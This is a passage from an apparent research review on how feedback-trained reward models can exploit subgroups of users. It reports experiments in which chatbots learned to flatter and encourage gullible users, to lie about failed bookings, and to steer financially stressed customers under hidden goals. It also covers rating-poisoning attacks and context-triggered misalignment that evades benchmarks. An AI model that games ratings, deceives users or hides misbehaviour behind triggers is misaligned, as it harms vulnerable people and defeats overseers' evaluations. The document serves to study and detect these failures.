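In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the separate preferences of two annotators from anonymous pairs by using the correct model of how the two behaved. This is consistent with the examples above because some mixtures leave traces in the pooled data, and a researcher who already knows the form of the mixture can use them. On a real dataset, nobody knows the form in advance, and a wrong guess could produce convincing groups that don't exist. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes clustering as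 hopeless when users are unlabelled and may have given only one comparison each.

The position paper's claim therefore holds for the way most comparisons reach a reward model, as anonymous pairs, but small changes in data collection would get around much of it. The paper itself asks for better reporting. It proposes that work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to serve people with differing values, should disclose four things:

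- which subgroups are in the data, and in what proportions
- the estimated preferences within each subgroup, with their uncertainty
- how much about the subgroups the data leave undetermined
- how far the results depend on the mixture of groups assumed at the start

The last item helps check the second. If the data don't identify the groups, the estimates for each group will mostly reflect the researchers' assumptions and will shift when those assumptions change. Neither item replaces linked answers. A team that kept only anonymous pairs could comply fully with the standard and still have little to report beyond its own uncertainty.

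### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to look for hidden context in ordinary preference data, without any information about the labellers. In distributional preference learning (DPL), the reward model gives each reply a distribution of scores. In the simpler of two versions, training works like this:

1. The model reads a reply and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
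2. To predict a comparison, it treats the two replies' scores as independent draws from their distributions. Reply a then wins with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

If reply a's mean is one point higher than the other reply's, it should win 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. A reply that wins some comparisons easily but unexpectedly loses others will therefore tend to get a wide distribution. The second version, called categorical, replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed set of scores.

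A statistic called r-squared summarises the result for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

The r² statistic is the share of the variation in scores that the replies themselves explain. On HH-RLHF, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone. It fell to 0.53 when the two were combined, even though the model had no information about which labels followed which criterion.

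The drop in r² from the separate parts to the mixture is more informative than the r² value itself. In the categorical version, r² was 0.63 and 0.53 on the separate parts and 0.41 on the mixture. The other version gave 0.53 on the mixture, so the same value occurred with both single and mixed criteria. A team with one dataset and no comparison would not know whether its r² was low.

The researchers then tested whether the distributions could make a reward model safer. They collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and paired each prompt with one safe and one harmful reply. A reward model failed on a prompt if it scored the harmful reply higher. For the risk-averse variants, they ranked replies by the 1st percentile of each reply's score distribution, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution.

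| Reward model | Labels used in training | Failures on jailbreak prompts | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

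When responses were ranked by their average scores, the DPL models failed more often than the standard one. The improvement came from ranking by the 1st percentile instead. For example, instructions for cutting down a stop sign had a higher mean score than a refusal, but also a wider distribution, because the two kinds of labels disagree about such replies. At the 1st percentile, the refusal ranked higher.

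These results from 2023 cover how reward models scored prepared replies, so they don't indicate how often jailbreaks work on current chatbots. They still show that a mixture of labelling criteria can show up in a reward model even when nobody recorded the criteria.

### What a wide distribution leaves open

A wide distribution indicates replies on which the labels seem to conflict, but it doesn't show which groups disagree or which of them is right. In the jailbreak test, the researchers already knew that the harmlessness labels should prevail, and using a low percentile happens to favour whoever objects most strongly.

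In the grant example, the percentile rule could pick either reply. Suppose silence scores 0 for everyone, and the grant reply scores −1 for 80% of students and +10 for the rest. The 1st percentile of the grant reply is then −1, so the rule picks silence. Now suppose instead that the grant reply scores 0 for everyone, and silence scores +1 for the same 80% and −10 for the rest. The 1st percentile of silence is then −10, so the rule picks the grant reply. Every student's preference between the two replies is the same in both descriptions. Which description DPL comes closer to depends on how the two replies do in comparisons with other replies.

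The width of the distribution is also an unreliable measure of disagreement between people. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods, including DPL's maximum-likelihood training, cannot reliably estimate from anonymous data how much a reward difference varies from person to person. Noise and forced choices between equally good replies can also widen a distribution. DPL is best used as its inventors suggest, to flag replies for people to read.

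Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that DPL also does not record which users dislike which replies. If a conversation has two replies, and each pleases half the users and annoys the other half, DPL produces the same two distributions whether the same half is annoyed both times or the halves swap. The conversation is unfair to one half in the first case but gives everyone one good reply in the second. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider this missing information unimportant for judging single replies, but it matters for a subgroup that a chatbot treats badly over many turns.

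Their alternative learns a set of complete reward functions without group labels. It starts with random candidates and goes through the recorded preferences one at a time in random order. At each preference, it drops the candidates that get it wrong, unless all the remaining ones do. Repeating this with new orders and small random changes to the survivors produces functions that satisfy different compatible sets of preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues instead use recorded annotator identities. Their algorithm trains several policies at once, estimates which one best predicts all of each annotator's choices, and retrains each policy mainly on the annotators assigned to it.

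Researchers need to check whether the components of such models correspond to real groups. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined reward models that combine several "experts", which a router weights according to the prompt. In the conventional versions, the router used all the experts almost equally. In one of these, 60.8% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert came from the category it seemed to represent, such as cooking or fiction. Penalties that pushed the model to use few experts per prompt and to make the experts differ raised that figure to 84.8%, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

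But those categories can be identified from the prompt. The router's input doesn't include who labelled a comparison, so it cannot separate two groups who disagree about the same prompt. Adjusting the router with 50 example choices representing one person's preferences improved the model's predictions by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the conventional version. To do the same for a neglected subgroup, a company would first have to know whose choices to use.

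## Do trained models in fact single out a minority?

Trained models have singled out a minority in simulation, in the experiment by Williams and colleagues where 2% of users were gullible. Nobody seems to have documented this in a deployed system. The best-known failure in a deployed system, ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, looks more like flattery of users in general.

The simulation started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In place of people, a second language model read each reply from the user's point of view and rated it from 1 to 10. Training ran in rounds:

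1. The chatbot has thousands of short conversations, each with a new opening message.
2. The top sixteenth of the conversations by rating count as thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
3. An algorithm called KTO, which resembles DPO but doesn't need paired answers, makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.
4. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

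The researchers did this in four settings, at first with users who all rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by gambling, drugs, theft or violence | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
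| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the algorithm can only reinforce replies the model produces, and the starting model mostly behaved well. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medicine to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory.

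### The 2% experiment

Assuming that every therapy user rewards bad advice is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues reran that setting with a mixture of users. Each user had a profile listing their age, job, history and character traits, like the notes a chatbot's memory might keep. The simulated ratings rewarded encouragement only for users whose traits implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users had traits that implied independence.

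The chatbot learned to encourage only the gullible users. It treated them about as badly when they were 2% of the population as when they were a much larger share. In an online summary, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of examples from such users matters more than their share. That fits the earlier formula for the optimal policy.

The way thumbs-up ratings were simulated may have contributed to this result, though. The published algorithm ranks all of a round's conversations together and gives a thumbs up to only the top 6.25%. If the gullible users gave the highest ratings, a 2% minority could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples. Real feedback isn't ranked this way, although a delighted user is presumably more likely to press the button than a mildly satisfied one.

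This is subgroup exploitation as defined earlier, because the gullible users' ratings rose while the quality of the advice fell, according to GPT-4o-mini's judgments of harm. It isn't neglect, because the chatbot's answer changed when the researchers altered only the user's character traits.

### Did the profiles give the answer away?

A sceptic could say that the researchers planted the result. They wrote "gullible" into the profiles and then rewarded the chatbot for exploiting gullible people. To test this, they changed what distinguished the two kinds of user:

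| What distinguished the users | Result |
|---|---|
| No profile, but a fairly clear difference in the opening message | The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with profiles |
| No profile, and an opening message in which the difference is hard to see | It struggled to tell users apart after one message, but not after two |
| Identical opening messages, so only the later conversation differed | 75% of conversations with gullible users were harmful, and 20% of the others |
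| Profiles that differed only in favourite colour, red or blue | It learned faster than with the "gullible" profiles |

The favourite-colour result is fairly good evidence against the objection. Liking red has nothing to do with being gullible, so the chatbot must have learned the connection from the ratings. The researchers think the word "gullible" may even have slowed training by making the chatbot more careful with those users at first.

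But these tests used an even split between the two kinds of user, and the 2% result may not carry over to weaker cues. If the rates from the case with identical opening messages held in a population with 2% gullible users, 93% of the harmful conversations would be with everyone else, and a random sample would quickly expose the problem. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on the mixture. With 98% of users penalising bad advice, training would probably suppress it unless the cue was much clearer. So the experiments show exploitation of a 2% minority with an explicit profile, and exploitation through subtle cues when half the users are vulnerable, but not exploitation of a 2% minority through subtle cues.

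### What the standard checks missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on three public benchmarks. The first tests whether a user's suggestion changes the model's answer to a quiz question. The second tests whether a user's claim to like a poem or an argument changes the model's feedback on it. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence with toxic text. Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of the therapy model's training users were gullible, its scores no longer differed from the original model's.

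Models trained in one setting sometimes misbehaved in another, and the one trained to give bad advice also lied about bookings, so the bad behaviour wasn't too narrow to matter outside its own setting. A likelier explanation for the 2% model's benchmark results is that the benchmark prompts contain no user profile, so nothing in them triggers the behaviour. When a reader of the online summary asked whether the benchmarks would show harm if the prompts included the gullible traits, one of the researchers guessed that they would, but hadn't yet tried it.

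One attempt at prevention was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so a team that relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best, and they failed in two different ways:

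- In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to recognise the problem. The booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings, which the judge caught, and instead raised doubts about whether the user should go at all, which it tended to miss.
- In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, and the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers think it extrapolated from the borderline conversations that remained, in which slightly worse advice got slightly better ratings.

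The therapy result suggests that exploitation can be hard to find by reading the training data, because the data that passed the filter contained few clearly harmful replies. The filter's removal rate was a useful warning, though, as it rose during training to nearly 100% of therapy conversations. These runs seem to have used only vulnerable users. If only 2% of users were vulnerable, the same rise would add at most about two percentage points to the overall removal rate, which a team could easily overlook unless it tracked the rate for each kind of user.

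The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gullible users to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it wrote that it had to validate a drug user's beliefs to keep him coming back, but such open statements were rare. The researchers draw no firm conclusions from this reasoning, because they had pressed the model hard to examine its motives and because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces a reply.

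### How far the result carries

The obvious weakness is that all the ratings came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that testing this on real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful, and that their result requires only that a small minority of users reward bad advice. Such users plausibly exist, since some people like to have their views confirmed and others judge a reply by how it feels now rather than by what it leads to. Still, the simulated users probably rewarded bad advice much more consistently than real ones would. A dependent user who sometimes resents being encouraged would give the harmful reply a smaller lead in reward, which, by the formula given earlier, would make that reply much less likely to dominate.

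The result may also depend on the size of the model. The researchers repeated the experiments in the four settings with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. But they don't report using the 2% mixture with Gemma, and even 27 billion parameters is small by current standards.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on newer and commercial models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They set up customer-service chatbots for 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. They first recorded which option each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other one. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, for example "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now."

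Of the 15 models, 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money as a reason to take the promoted option. Among the nine open models, the hidden goal raised the rate of such arguments by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. The models used these arguments slightly less with customers who admitted to knowing little than with those who claimed to know a lot. GPT-6.1-sol rarely followed the hidden goal, recommending the promoted option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

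So fairly capable models can adapt their pressure to a weakness that a user reveals. Because the chatbot's operator told them what to promote, the experiment doesn't show that training on feedback would teach a large model to look for weaknesses on its own. The GPT-6.1-sol result also suggests that some current models resist even direct instructions.

Another objection is that companies have traditionally trained on judgements from paid labellers, not users, which Williams and colleagues concede leaves less room for targeting. The policy usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on labellers in general. But when labellers hold the conversations themselves, as some of Anthropic's did, what they type may reveal something about them.

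This limits exploitation of subgroups of people, but the policy can still behave differently on different kinds of prompt. In the failed bookings, for example, a false confirmation is likely to please anyone who can't see the error, so the lie works on all users, but only in conversations where the tool has failed. The tool always failed in the experiment, but in a real product it might fail once in a hundred bookings, which would confine the lying to an observable 1% of conversations.

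As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2% result, either with real users or with a larger model. The closest work is an attack on a 7-billion-parameter model in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025). An attacker asks the chatbot to flip a coin and give either a true or a false statement, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them malicious, the model tended to repeat the false claim to anyone who asked about the topic, and its general ability hardly suffered. To see how strong the effect could get, the researchers also put the false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions, and its score on a general knowledge test went from 63.2% to 62.9%.

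The experiment supports the claim that a few hundred ratings can change a model without affecting its benchmark scores. But the attackers are the minority and all the other users are the victims, so the experiment doesn't confirm that training singles out vulnerable people.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case from a deployed system. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

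Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests of personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. A small A/B test with users also looked good on overall measures such as thumbs up and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured sycophancy. It trusted the offline and A/B results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also admits that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

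Averages misled OpenAI here because it lacked the right measure, and there is no evidence that they hid a subgroup. Since the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic in general, a sycophancy test on a random sample of prompts would probably have caught it. Breaking down the thumbs-up ratings by type of user might not have helped. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred sycophantic answers, and that none of the traits measured, including gender, agreeableness and how much someone used AI, significantly changed that preference. If this holds for ChatGPT's users, satisfaction would have risen in nearly every group that OpenAI looked at.

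The harm may have been spread much less evenly than the behaviour. Encouragement to act on impulse is a minor annoyance to most people but dangerous to someone in a crisis. Both conditions for exploitation, higher ratings and worse outcomes, could therefore hold among vulnerable users even if ChatGPT treated everyone alike. OpenAI also says that a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This part of its account is the closest to the therapy experiment, where the profiles imitated such memories. OpenAI has not published a comparison of ChatGPT's replies with and without the memories, which it would need to find out whether ChatGPT treated some people worse than others.

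### Reports from vulnerable users

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses what people wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. In about 9.5% of the discussions, users expressed serious concern, for example that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts or made people feel justified in cutting off friends and family. Others valued the same behaviour, and some described ChatGPT as an accessible form of therapy.

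People who post about a chatbot are not a representative sample, so the 9.5% is weak evidence of how many users were harmed. The posts do illustrate why ratings are a poor guide, since someone who finds constant agreement comforting will rate it highly whether it helps or harms them.

Williams and colleagues point to two more extreme cases from 2023 news reports. One chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth, and another man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot made by Chai Research. Both platforms are among the few publicly known to optimise for user feedback, and the researchers think the Chai conversations resemble their own models' output. The cases are suggestive, but there are other explanations. Companion chatbots probably attract more lonely and distressed people than other products, and a company that trains on feedback may also do less safety training.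 The news reports don't show how the same chatbots answered other users in similar conversations, so they can't establish that either man was treated differently.

### Larger models that misbehave only in some contexts

There is better evidence that larger models can confine bad behaviour to certain inputs, but it comes from a different kind of training. Earlier work found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding harmless training data removes this misalignment.

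In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were normal. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to food, such as how to make a quick buck. But when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. On a test of truthfulness that didn't mention fish or the sea, it did as well as the original GPT-4o.

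The effect was much larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same kind of general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code:

| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
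| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not solve the problem either. The models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code. Nobody had yet tested the therapy chatbot this way, by adding the triggering cue to ordinary evaluation questions, but the result makes the researcher's guess about the benchmarks more plausible. It also matches the therapy result with safety data, which improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in place.

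Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2025, in a model after additional RLHF. The Anthropic researchers call it context-dependent misalignment. The finding is a reason not to treat good behaviour in ordinary conversation as proof that a problem is gone.

As in subgroup exploitation, the bad behaviour in these cases depends on something visible in the input, so an evaluation without that cue will miss it. But the cases don't meet the definition used here. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, so there was no reward to exploit, and the trigger was a topic or a format rather than a type of person. The misaligned answers also went well beyond anything in the training data, whereas the therapy chatbot did what it had learned from the ratings.

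Well-behaved training examples can also cause misalignment in a single area. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four small models on well-behaved answers in areas such as privacy and gender equality, and they became more misaligned in the area they had been trained on. Most stayed close to normal in the other areas. The main exception was a Llama model that gave misaligned answers about privacy 13% of the time after training on safety, compared with 31.2% after training on privacy. A general alignment test could easily miss such a local change, and a team that had checked its training data would have no reason to look for one.

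## When is treating a group differently exploitation?

Hardly anyone would defend the therapy chatbot that told a gambler to sell her pharmacy's stock. Most differences in how a model treats people are harder to judge, and many are desirable. For example, a professional programmer and a beginner who ask about the same bug need different answers, as Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*.

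A model can treat groups differently without exploitation, because the definition of exploitation compares a subgroup after training with the same subgroup before training, not with other subgroups. For example, it isn't exploitation if answers to beginners become simpler, and so less like the answers to experts, when beginners like the simpler answers more and learn more from them. But the definition also needs a measure of the true reward, and whether a change counts as exploitation can depend on which measure the evaluator picks.

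### Four hard cases

Suppose a user loves hearing that every idea is brilliant, gives those replies a thumbs up, and regrets it a year later after quitting a job because of that praise. Whether the true reward fell depends on when the evaluator asks the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found both approval and regret among users of Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. But in about 50 cases, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and they often regretted it immediately, with comments like "it wasn't me".

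Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 young adults pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Only 17 saw the excessive flattery as manipulative. Across the study's 11 kinds of manipulation, most participants resisted what they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. If someone knows that a reply is flattery, still wants it, and comes to no other harm, we have little basis for calling it exploitation.

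If a community likes blunt, slangy answers, training might drop the caveats for its members. They might then rate the new answers higher while a panel used to polite prose rates them lower. Both inequalities would hold, but a finding of exploitation would be wrong if the answers still contained the same information, and right if they had lost a warning that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol. The evaluator can tell which is the case by scoring content and manner separately, and letting the community judge the manner.

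Users may have good or bad reasons for voting against refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that every style of refusal lowered users' opinion of the reply. It also reports that people with harmful intentions reacted worse to a justified refusal than innocent people did to an unjustified one, so low ratings can be a sign that the model refused the right person. But innocent users may also object to how a model refuses. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of 3,200 responses, most models gave ethical reasons for refusing, which shifts the blame onto the user.

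Training that makes a model comply more often with harmless requests is an improvement. But if training makes the model help someone stalk an ex-partner, the user may be delighted and never regret it. The true reward then goes up if it is judged only by the user's interests, because that measure leaves out the victim. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose interests count. Reporting harm to third parties separately seems cleanest, since the user in this case is not the one being exploited.

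The last case is a minority whose considered values most people dislike. Suppose members of a strict religious community want marriage advice that follows their rules. If training teaches the model to give it, they approve, even after reflection, but a panel drawn from the general population rates the new answers as worse. An evaluator who used that panel as the reference standard would mistake serving the community well for exploitation. The evaluator would also miss the opposite failure, in which the model steers members away from their rules and the panel approves. Using the community's own judgement avoids both errors, but its members may disagree with each other, and an evaluator who asks only its leaders could overlook a member who wants to leave.

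### Choosing a reference standard

| Reference standard | Catches | Misses | Whose values it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's ratings in the moment | Rude, confusing or irrelevant answers | Harm that comes later or that users can't see | The users', as they feel at the time |
| The group's judgement after reflection or with full information | Regret, and deception that has come to light | False beliefs that users keep | The users', and those of whoever selects the information |
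| Later outcomes | Harm that users don't recognise | Slow or private harm, and harm with several possible causes | Those of whoever decides which outcomes matter |
| Outside experts | Errors and risks that take training to spot | Needs and customs the experts don't know | The profession's |
| A language-model judge | Obvious problems, in very large samples | Subtle harm, and norms the judge handles badly | Those in its training and instructions |

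An evaluator can't detect exploitation using ratings given in the moment if the model was trained on those same ratings. The proxy and the reference standard are then the same measurement, so one can't rise while the other falls.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how far ratings and outcomes can diverge. A user who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out:

rating in the moment ≈ expected benefit, given what the user now believes

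later outcome = benefit, given what is actually true

A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making the user too optimistic. In the experiment, simulated customers asked a shopping chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

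When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average outcome fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. The same training run counts as an improvement if we judge it by satisfaction, but as exploitation if we judge it by outcomes. The harm affected customers in general, not a subgroup.

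Liang and colleagues then tested two models on 200 real people. They had trained one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings that a simulated customer gave after learning some of the consequences.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
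| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per model, the difference in the top row is well within sampling error, so the two models would be tied on immediate ratings alone. Every other row clearly favours the second model.

Shopping is an easy case, because everyone agrees that a product should have the feature the customer needs. Reflection works less well when nobody corrects the user. Sharma and colleagues also found about 50 cases in which people seemed to adopt conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had validated. Some lost money or became isolated, yet most still held these beliefs. The researchers report that conversations of this kind got more thumbs up than average. They could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed many people who changed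 their minds later.

Experts can recognise such harm, but they need criteria they can apply consistently. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two human raters judged 50 replies to sensitive requests. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.85 on whether the model had refused but only 0.20 on whether the reply was psychologically well grounded. The second figure is low partly because kappa counts a near miss on a five-point scale as a complete disagreement. Still, a small decline on such a criterion would be hard to interpret. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for users with psychosis, in which clinicians help set the criteria and the researchers check that raters agree on them.

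Language-model judges are much cheaper and have a good overall record. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. In *AfriGuard* (2026), human reviewers accepted more than 87% of a judge's safety labels for replies in African languages. But these averages can hide failures confined to subgroups, the same kind of failure the judge is supposed to find.

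In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), for example, two models refused in English to explain how to run a deepfake advertisement without the spokesperson's permission, but both answered in Telugu, and one gave step-by-step instructions. The judge accepted those instructions because they ended with a short section on ethics. *DialogGuard* (2025) reports that judges also tend to prefer longer answers even when people see no improvement. This bias puts the community that likes blunt answers at a disadvantage. Evaluators can correct some of these errors statistically with human labels from the subgroup, but they then have to decide which of its members should provide the labels.

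### Is averaging the error, or the protection?

Gârbacea argues against averaging preferences across users at all. Under a shared reward model, people with minority preferences on directness, formality and detail lose on all three. A reward that depends on the user could serve them better without making the majority worse off. Gârbacea also argues that averaging encourages reward hacking, because contradictory labels leave artefacts in the reward model that a policy can exploit. This is an argument from a position paper, not an experimental result.

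Critics answer that personalisation gives the policy the cues it needs to target people. Williams and colleagues describe personalisation and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, as two aspects of the same thing. In their simulation, the chatbot could earn the maximum reward only by adapting to both gullible and non-gullible users, so exploiting the gullible ones counted as successful personalisation in training. They expect the problem to get worse if each user has a separately adapted model. They also warn that a user's feedback could, even by accident, train a chatbot to behave harmfully only with that user.

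Personalising the reward model adds a further risk. Suppose 2% of users reward a harmful reply and 98% reject it. A shared reward model that can't tell the two groups apart will give the reply a low score, because most of the ratings it averages are negative. The averaging that causes neglect can therefore also prevent exploitation. A personalised model will learn the minority's ratings accurately and give the reply a high score for the people it harms.

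But the protection is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues tested a shared reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, and had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers. The model was less biased towards answers that took over the user's judgement than users' ratings would suggest, but using it to pick answers didn't substantially reduce their share, or raise it.

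Gârbacea proposes limits to guard against manipulation. Style, tone and level of detail may vary freely, but value-laden topics, emotional situations and vulnerable users need safeguards such as transparency and user control. Facts, safety information and protection of third parties should be the same for everyone. These limits would settle the cases of the blunt community and the stalker fairly well. Flattery is harder because it is a matter of tone but can seriously harm some people. Safeguards for vulnerable users also require somebody to identify them, and if that information reaches the policy, the policy could use it to target them. Using the information only in the evaluation would be safer.

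### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who defends common standards has to explain why an evaluator may overrule adults about what is good for them. Gârbacea objects that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulation, through homogenisation. Sharma and colleagues worry about users handing their judgement over to AI, but they don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they reject training assistants to hold predetermined "good" values. An assistant that substitutes its own values for the user's can also disempower that person, even if it is designed with good intentions.

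The most convincing reply is to let users revise their own judgements. The shoppers who returned their purchases changed their minds once they knew the facts, and nobody had to tell them what to value. This is a good reason to prefer the group's informed judgement when it is available, while holding every group to the same standards for factual accuracy and harm to others.

An informed judgement from the people affected isn't always available. Sharma and colleagues think that immediate safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis, and people who still hold a false belief cannot give an informed judgement about it. In these cases a finding of harm involves some paternalism, and the evaluator should justify it by concrete losses, such as money or contact with family, rather than by disapproval of the belief. But acting on the finding need not restrict anyone. A company can stop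 training on ratings that reward flattery and still let users ask for praise.

### What to state in advance

An evaluator who chooses the reference standard after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the preferred conclusion. Even if nothing has changed, five independent standards with a 5% false-alarm rate each will produce at least one apparent decline 23% of the time. To make a finding of exploitation checkable, the evaluator should state beforehand:

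- the rule that defines the subgroup, and the starting model for the comparison
- the proxy reward and the reference standard, which must be separate measurements
- who will judge, what they will know, and how long after the conversation they will do it
- whose interests count, and which differences in style or values are acceptable
- how large a decline counts as harm, given the sampling error
- which standard takes priority if two of them disagree

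For feedback on manuscripts, the subgroup might be users who mention that they have written their first novel. The evaluator could randomly assign them to the starting model or the trained one, then ask them a month later, after they have read an editor's report, whether the chatbot's feedback was useful. Exploitation would mean that the trained model got more thumbs up than the starting model, but the share of its users who later said the feedback was useful was at least five percentage points lower. A reader who thinks that a month is too short, or that editors are too harsh on first novels, could dispute that specific choice.

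## How are the subgroups to be found?

An evaluator can write a rule defining a subgroup only after somebody has thought of that subgroup. Suppose a writing assistant overpraises people's first novels and nobody on the team suspects it. Whether the team finds out depends on what the preference data record about people and prompts, and on how well an automatic search can make up for information missing from the data.

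### Using what the data record about people

The easiest rules for defining subgroups use facts recorded when the data were collected. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually detailed set of such facts. Before talking to any chatbot, 1,500 participants filled in a survey covering their age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence. They also stated what they used language models for, and described in their own words what they valued and how an AI should behave. A pseudonymous ID links every rating in the dataset to these answers.

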